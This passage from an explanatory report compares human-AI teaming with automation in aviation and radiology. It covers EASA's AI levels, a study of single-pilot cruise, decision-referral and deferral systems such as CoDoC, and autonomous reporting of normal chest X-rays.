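| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Shared, with the human able to take over |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts, with limited human intervention | Mainly the AI |
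| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts without human intervention | The AI |

The classification helps identify what a test should measure. At Level 1, the AI affects the flight only through the person it advises, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence of safety. At Level 3B, the AI's own performance matters most. Level 2B is the hardest to test because the result depends on how well a person supervises a system that usually acts correctly by itself, as a driver does with a driver-assistance system.

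EASA has been developing its expectations in a series of concept papers. The second, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and groups the human-factors objectives under five headings: explaining the AI's output during operation, human-AI teaming, the form of interaction (such as speech or a display), managing errors, and managing AI failures. Its worked examples include software that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot, an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing, and an imagined AI partner for pilots called Proxima.

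On June 3, 2026, EASA published a proposed third paper and invited comments until August 12. The paper adds other kinds of AI and extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be at a remote location or not present at all (EASA, 2026).

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA has also begun to write rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 14 on human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

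That paper sets no numerical pass mark for the joint performance of human and AI. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and how the designers handled alerts, explanations, override and training. It also stresses that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. These questions are sensible, but two authorities could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the answers are good enough.

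The absence of a number is consistent with EASA's view that nobody can reliably predict how often crews will make errors. But that argument is weaker for some AI tools than for cockpit emergencies. An AI that suggests radio frequencies would make thousands of suggestions a day, so its makers could measure how often pilots accept a wrong one, as researchers have done with radiologists.

EASA takes a stricter view of human checking than the FDA does in its exemption for decision-support software. The FDA asks whether a professional *can* independently review the basis for a recommendation. In the conference paper, EASA suggests that organisations may use an AI tool without formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which takes more than glancing at a plausible answer. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should have to qualify.

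### One pilot in the cockpit during cruise

The clearest recent example of a comparison with a human team is a study that EASA commissioned. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that, on long flights, one pilot could sleep during cruise while the other flies alone with more automation, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots. EASA wanted to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

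Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared a proposal to leave one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes with current two-pilot practice. Current practice included the naps that one pilot may already take in the cockpit, which last at most 45 minutes and are followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully.

Fatal airline accidents are far too rare for an experiment to compare accident rates. The researchers instead described how two pilots handle a list of situations, such as an engine failure, a fire, bad weather or a sick passenger, and asked what would change with only one pilot at the controls. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic simulators. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator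 to study normal flight and failures.

They concluded that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated, mostly because a second pilot does more than share the flying in ordinary conditions. How well one pilot flies in those conditions was a minor concern. In the A320 experiment, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower.

In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match pilots at this. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working. Software could detect illogical commands, but a pilot may have no reason to give any commands for long stretches of a cruise. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, though a cargo flight may have no cabin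 crew. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average.

In their companion report, Rutten and colleagues cite US data on pilots who became incapacitated between 1980 and 1989. In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The aircraft and operations were different, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of the second pilot, but it is hard to explain if the second pilot made no difference.

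**Catching mistakes.** In the A350 experiment, one pilot who was alone when a passenger fell ill chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The choice stood until the second pilot returned and the two reviewed it together. A computer could check some predictable tasks, such as a performance calculation, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague's check on every decision. People who check their own work are prone to repeat their errors.

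People who have just woken think less clearly for a while, a state called *sleep inertia*, which earlier studies suggest can last up to 35 minutes. A resting pilot woken by an emergency is therefore least useful when a second pilot is most needed. Many pilots in the experiments thought it unrealistic to wait for a fixed recovery period before helping, especially if the captain had been asleep. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask.

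In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Pilots go a little over two hours on average before needing the toilet, but they would have to stay strapped in alone for 150 minutes.

Some of the evidence was more favorable to the proposal. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just come out of a single-pilot period. But the resting pilot was awake and had been back in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire began, so the test does not show what would happen if a fire started while one pilot was asleep. The sample was also small. The proposal might reduce fatigue later in the flight by giving each pilot more chances to sleep, but the researchers could not determine whether it would.

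The study's conclusion is also narrower than some who cite it suggest. The study did not demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two, but that does not mean it showed one pilot to be less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to install, so the study could not judge how well these would replace a second pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, whose members have jobs at stake, cites the study to support its view that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The study supports that claim for current cockpits but does not show that it will hold for all future ones.

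The burden of proof still falls on those who want to remove a pilot, because two-pilot crews already protect passengers. A comparison with a lone pilot in an older cockpit would have hidden the loss of a colleague who can notice that the plane is heading for the wrong airport or that the other pilot is fainting.

EASA has accepted the conclusion and changed its plans. It will concentrate on introducing better cockpit technology, including systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, on flights that still have two pilots. It will consider new ways of crewing an aircraft only if these systems prove their benefit there. Two-pilot flights are a good place to test an alertness monitor because its alarms can be compared with what the other pilot saw, but they are a poorer guide to how a pilot would behave alone for two and a half hours with nobody to talk to.

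## Whether weak assisted performance argues for full automation or for better assistance

EASA kept two pilots in the cockpit because nobody could show that a machine would do everything the second pilot does. In medicine the situation is often reversed, and an AI on its own outscores the experts who are using it. Some people conclude that the experts should step aside, others that they need a better way of working with the AI. The gap in scores can't show which conclusion is right.

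### The argument for automation

The argument needs four premises:

1. In a fair study, the AI alone did better than experts who used it.
2. The AI would keep that lead in ordinary practice.
3. No affordable change in how the experts use the AI would close the gap.
4. Whatever the experts add besides accuracy is worth less than the accuracy lost by keeping them.

If all four conditions hold for some group of cases, the AI should decide those cases alone. A study that finds the AI outperforms the team supports only the first condition.

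Whether AI alone outperforms a radiologist depends on the product. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested software from Vara, which funded the work, on mammograms from two German sites that had supplied no training data. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single unaided radiologist. Full automation with that software would have made screening worse. Newer systems can do better, as ScreenTrustCAD showed in Sweden, so a hospital has to check how the version it plans to use compares with radiologists.

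### Whether the AI would keep its lead in practice

An AI given only an image lacks information that experts use. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Developers could also give the software the referral letter, since language models can read such notes. But that works only if somebody has asked the patient about weight loss and written down the answer.

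Radiologists have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. What is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one, and after an operation, whoever reads the X-ray has to distinguish expected changes from complications. An AI could do well on a test set with few unusual patients and still do badly in a hospital with many.

The best reply is that people miss things too. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink, a program from the company Oxipit, flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 percentage points more than the radiologists' reports had identified. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because radiologists may deliberately leave old or harmless abnormalities out of a report. Very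 high sensitivity also tends to bring more false alarms. In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, software set to exceed 99% sensitivity recognised only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays as normal.

### What experts add besides accuracy

Accountability is the most common objection to removing the expert. The instructions for commercial radiology software usually make the professional who uses it responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional sees the case. Nash and colleagues found no established framework for deciding whether the manufacturer or the hospital should answer for an error, but legislators could assign that responsibility. If a radiologist signs AI reports without time to check them, patients can hold someone responsible for errors but have little protection from them.

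Patients' wishes also count against full automation for now. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Patients might answer differently if they had to choose between an AI's report today and a radiologist's next month. UK data protection law lets people opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so hospitals would need to keep a human alternative.

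The strongest consideration in favor of full automation is delay. Nash and colleagues expect the UK's shortfall of radiologists to reach 40% by 2028. An estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. For patients facing such waits, the realistic alternative to an AI's report is a late human one, and a disease may progress while they wait.

Automating normal chest X-rays would relieve only part of the shortage. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging. If an AI cleared a fifth of them, radiologists would have 8% fewer examinations to read, but their reading time would fall by less than 8% because CT and MRI scans take longer to read.

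The remaining work could also become harder. Radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may tire sooner and lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees also need normal images to learn from. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist, which would use up some of the time saved.

These objections are weaker when the AI decides only clear cases. A hospital can name someone responsible for a narrow automated service and let patients opt out of it, while radiologists continue to handle the cases that require context.

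### Changing how experts use the AI

Having experts record their judgement before they see the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, but it can also make them reluctant to change their minds. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists judged 75 prostate MRI scans unaided, then looked at an AI's answer and made a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone scored 69.3%.

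Each radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 scans and switched to its answer on only about five. When they overruled it, they were right 44% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following the AI.

At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 scans with the AI's answer visible from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both experiments, they scored 64.7%, compared with 65.7% when they judged first. The AI scored 70.0%. Judging first took a median of 145 seconds per scan, compared with 116 when the answer was visible from the start. The order also made no significant difference to physicians' total scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

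Judging first therefore makes most sense when the AI is weak or its reliability is unknown. It also gives the hospital the record of independent human answers needed to work out which cases the AI should decide.

**Hiding advice when the AI is unsure** avoids the situation in which Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions worsened radiologists' performance. In the design by Leibig and colleagues, radiologists see no AI assessment of uncertain cases before forming their own. But if the software labels only clearly normal images, radiologists may learn to take a missing label as a sign that something might be wrong, and call back more healthy women for further tests. Leibig and colleagues simulated the design, so they could not observe whether this happens.

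**Showing confidence or explanations** is meant to help people decide when to follow the AI. Confidence scores do not help readers who ignore them, as the less experienced pathologists did when the AI misread larynx slides. Showing the location of a finding has better support. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, even on images it had wrongly labelled "normal", although practice may have contributed. The researchers suggest that the boxes save radiologists attention, which they can then give to images without boxes.

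Written or visual explanations are less dependable. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomized experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Explanations did not offset this loss. The review also cites evidence that heat maps, which are supposed to show what part of an image influenced the AI, often locate disease poorly on chest X-rays.

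Training with feedback might teach experts when the AI is reliable. Before their second experiment, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how many of their changes of mind had been right or wrong. The radiologists had to answer a question about the figures to prove they had read them, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Eight radiologists are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers changed the order of the advice at the same time. The feedback may also have failed because a radiologist can learn from a total score to trust the AI more in general, but not which scans to trust it on. Feedback on individual cases could teach that, and Berger and colleagues tentatively linked this kind of feedback to better teamwork.

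**A second check only when the AI disagrees** leaves experts undisturbed the rest of the time. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a screening service in which two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If both cleared the woman but the AI flagged her, an arbitrator reviewed the mammogram. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with few additional recalls, and 83% of the extra cancers were invasive.

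This arrangement can't dismiss a cancer that the radiologists have already found, but it also can't dismiss their false alarms or save them reading time. A similar check could help physicians who leave out appropriate actions, as many did in NOHARM. Software could compare the physician's finished plan with its own and list only the serious omissions.

A group of assisted experts can sometimes beat the AI. In the first prostate experiment, the majority vote of the eight radiologists, taken after they had seen the AI's answers, was right on 73.3% of scans, compared with 69.3% for the AI. In the second, the vote was right on 75% and the AI on 76%. Few hospitals could afford eight readers per scan.

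When one expert reviews every case, none of these changes has reliably raised the expert's performance to the level of a much stronger AI. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments, so it is weak evidence that no redesign could work. A hospital can also change which cases the expert decides.

### Automating only the most reliable cases

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 scans by its confidence, and a hospital has measured how many answers are right in each group:

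| AI's confidence | Scans | AI alone | Expert with AI | Expert alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 600 | 594 | 582 | 564 |
| Fairly high | 250 | 225 | 220 | 210 |
| Low | 150 | 90 | 103 | 114 |
| Total | 1,000 | 909 | 905 | 888 |

Of the three arrangements, the hospital makes the fewest errors when the AI decides the 850 scans on which its confidence is very high or fairly high and unaided experts decide the other 150. Together they get 819 + 114 = 933 scans right, while the AI alone gets 909 and experts who review every scan with its help get 905. That means 67 errors, compared with 91 under full automation and 95 under universal review, and experts read 85% fewer scans than under universal review. If the hospital compares only the totals for the AI alone and for assisted experts, it will favour full automation.

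The experts might do worse when they see only difficult scans. Partial automation would still beat full automation unless the experts' accuracy on those scans fell from 76% to 60%.

The seriousness of the errors could change the answer. In the very-high-confidence group, the AI makes 6 errors and assisted experts make 18. Suppose the AI's errors include 3 missed cancers and the experts' include 1, and that a missed cancer is as bad as ten lesser errors. The AI's errors are then equivalent to 33 lesser errors and the experts' to 27, so experts should review that group after all. Before automating a group of cases, a hospital therefore needs to know both the number and the kinds of errors the AI makes in that group.

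### Decision referral and CoDoC

Leibig and colleagues call their version of this idea *decision referral*. The AI gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. It reports a mammogram as normal if the score is below a lower threshold, and sends all others to a radiologist, who reads them without seeing the AI's assessment. A safety-net alert appears if the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in a mammogram that scored above an upper threshold.

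The researchers applied these rules to old mammograms from the two sites, using the decisions radiologists had made at the time:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The same AI did worse than a radiologist when it classified every examination, but improved on the radiologist's performance when it classified only those it could classify with high confidence. It correctly cleared 63% of the normal examinations. One threshold setting cleared 74% with about the same sensitivity as a radiologist. Another cleared 45% but raised sensitivity to 93.3%, with more false alarms than a radiologist.

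The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic "normal" and every alert, but in PRAIM they rejected more than half the alerts. The simulation also counted only cancers that double reading had found at the time, so it can't show how decision referral would handle cancers that both readers missed.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a more systematic way to choose which cases go to clinicians. Its system, CoDoC, works with an existing AI without changing it. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It then estimates, for each score, whether the clinician or the AI is more likely to be right.

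The user first chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC then looks for the rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Suppose the past cases include 400 women with cancer and 20,000 without. In one narrow range of scores, the AI clears everyone, including 4 women with cancer and 200 without. Clinicians had flagged 3 of the 4 and wrongly flagged 10 of the 200. Sending these cases to clinicians would raise sensitivity by 0.75 percentage points (3 in 400) and lower specificity by 0.05 points (10 in 20,000). That is worthwhile for any λ above about 0.06.

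With so few cancers in each range, chance can easily distort the estimates. CoDoC therefore smooths them across neighbouring scores instead of treating every small fluctuation as real. The researchers tested it on mammograms that it had not learned from:

| Sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UK, two readers and arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
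| US, one reader, first dataset | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| US, one reader, second dataset | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

(UK sensitivity is low partly because the test counted every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram.)

In the UK test, CoDoC cut human reading by 66%. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a reduction of about a fifth, though the paper's summary gives 25%. The most striking result came from the second US dataset, where the AI alone had much worse sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists but still improved specificity without changing sensitivity when it decided only some cases. That test included only about 30 cancers, so the gain in specificity is much better established than the unchanged sensitivity.

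Delegation does not always help. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC outperformed both clinicians and the AI alone when used with three of five commercial products. With the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the AI's confidence could have significantly improved results. A hospital therefore has to check that its AI's scores identify cases on which clinicians do better. These results come from past decisions, made when clinicians read every case.

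### Role separation and the case for AI teammates

In July 2025, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol proposed dividing the work between radiologists and AI more generally, instead of having both judge the same case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial, which describes three forms of *role separation*:

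- *AI first*: the AI prepares the case, for example by collecting relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- *Doctor first*: the radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation*: the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol argue that a single shared process makes both automation bias and automation neglect more likely, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. They expect hospitals to combine different ways of dividing the work. For example, a trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight but have doctors go first when teaching residents.

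Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising form. It also has the most direct support, from decision referral, CoDoC and the calculations by Agarwal and colleagues. The other forms still have the problem of reliance. A radiologist may never learn of a previous cancer if the AI leaves it out of the history it prepares, and somebody has to notice the mistakes in any report the AI drafts.

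Drafting may still be a reasonable job for AI. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI-written preliminary reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. But similar acceptance rates do not show how well radiologists would correct errors in the AI's drafts.

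The commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) takes the opposing view that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. It notes that Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, but the test used text conversations, with no real patients or clinical responsibility. It also cites a Stanford experiment in which a system built from the best individual AI components reached 67.7% diagnostic accuracy, while a better-integrated system of weaker components reached 77.4%.

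The point about AMIE is a fair challenge to the claim that an AI's lead will hold in practice. The Stanford result is a good reason to test whole systems, but both systems were entirely AI, so it does not show that adding a physician would help. The commentary's most practical examples are programs that write notes while a doctor talks to a patient. There, the human and the AI do different jobs, which is close to what Rajpurkar and Topol recommend.

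The two sides agree on low-risk, high-volume tasks such as reporting normal chest X-rays, for which *Beyond autonomy* also accepts autonomous AI. They disagree mainly about how far to extend autonomy to complex diagnosis and treatment, where there is much less evidence that an AI can recognise the cases it should leave to a doctor.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Europe already permits some autonomous reporting. ChestLink was the first product certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays on its own, and Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted it, according to Oxipit. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's certificate for normal mammograms covers 32 European countries. Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK because radiation rules require a human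 to sign off every report.

The studies differ greatly in how many X-rays the software could clear:

| Study | X-rays | Cleared by AI | Missed among those cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10 |
| Finnish primary care | 9,579 | about 1,700 (18%) | about 10 |
| NHS trusts, 2023 | about 4,700 | about 940 (20%) | 36, none clinically significant |
| NHS hospitals, 2026 | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 clinically significant |
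| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 936,252 (72%) | 749 |

(The last row and the Danish counts come from a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The Finnish counts follow from percentages published by Oxipit. The NHS rows come from *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) and from Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*.)

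Autonomous reporting saves the most work where most people are healthy, as among visa applicants. In the Danish hospitals, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, so the software could clear few of them. Of the 130 it cleared, 10 were abnormal. Studies also define a miss differently, with some counting any abnormality and Storey and colleagues counting only those that experts considered clinically significant.

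The study by Storey and colleagues is the most informative for the UK. For 12 months, the software analysed X-rays at five hospital sites in a *silent trial*, meaning its output did not affect patients' care. The researchers put the rate of clinically significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays. But only the 12,422 X-rays that the software classified as normal would have gone unread, so the risk for those patients was about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped other structures. Radiologists' reports helped identify the misses, so the study can't show how many abnormalities the radiologists missed themselves.

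Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion from 11 studies that autonomous triage is ready for clinical use is too confident as a general claim. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias. The only large study under real-world conditions was their own, and their table lists no false alarms among its 575,549 X-rays. Perfect specificity on that scale is implausible, so they may have counted some false alarms as correct.

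A more cautious approach is to introduce autonomy in stages. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends first running the software on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how much of the work it could automate there. The software would then produce preliminary reports under supervision before producing final ones. The supervised stage lets a hospital find local problems while a radiologist can still correct them.

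After that, the hospital can no longer check the software in the usual way, by comparing its answers with radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. If they read 5% of 12,422 cleared X-rays, or about 620 a year, they would expect one or two significant misses at the miss rate Storey and colleagues found. If the software's miss rate doubled, they would expect about three, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the hospital would also need to identify patients who were diagnosed with a serious disease, such as lung cancer, after an automatic all-clear, and re-examine their X-rays.
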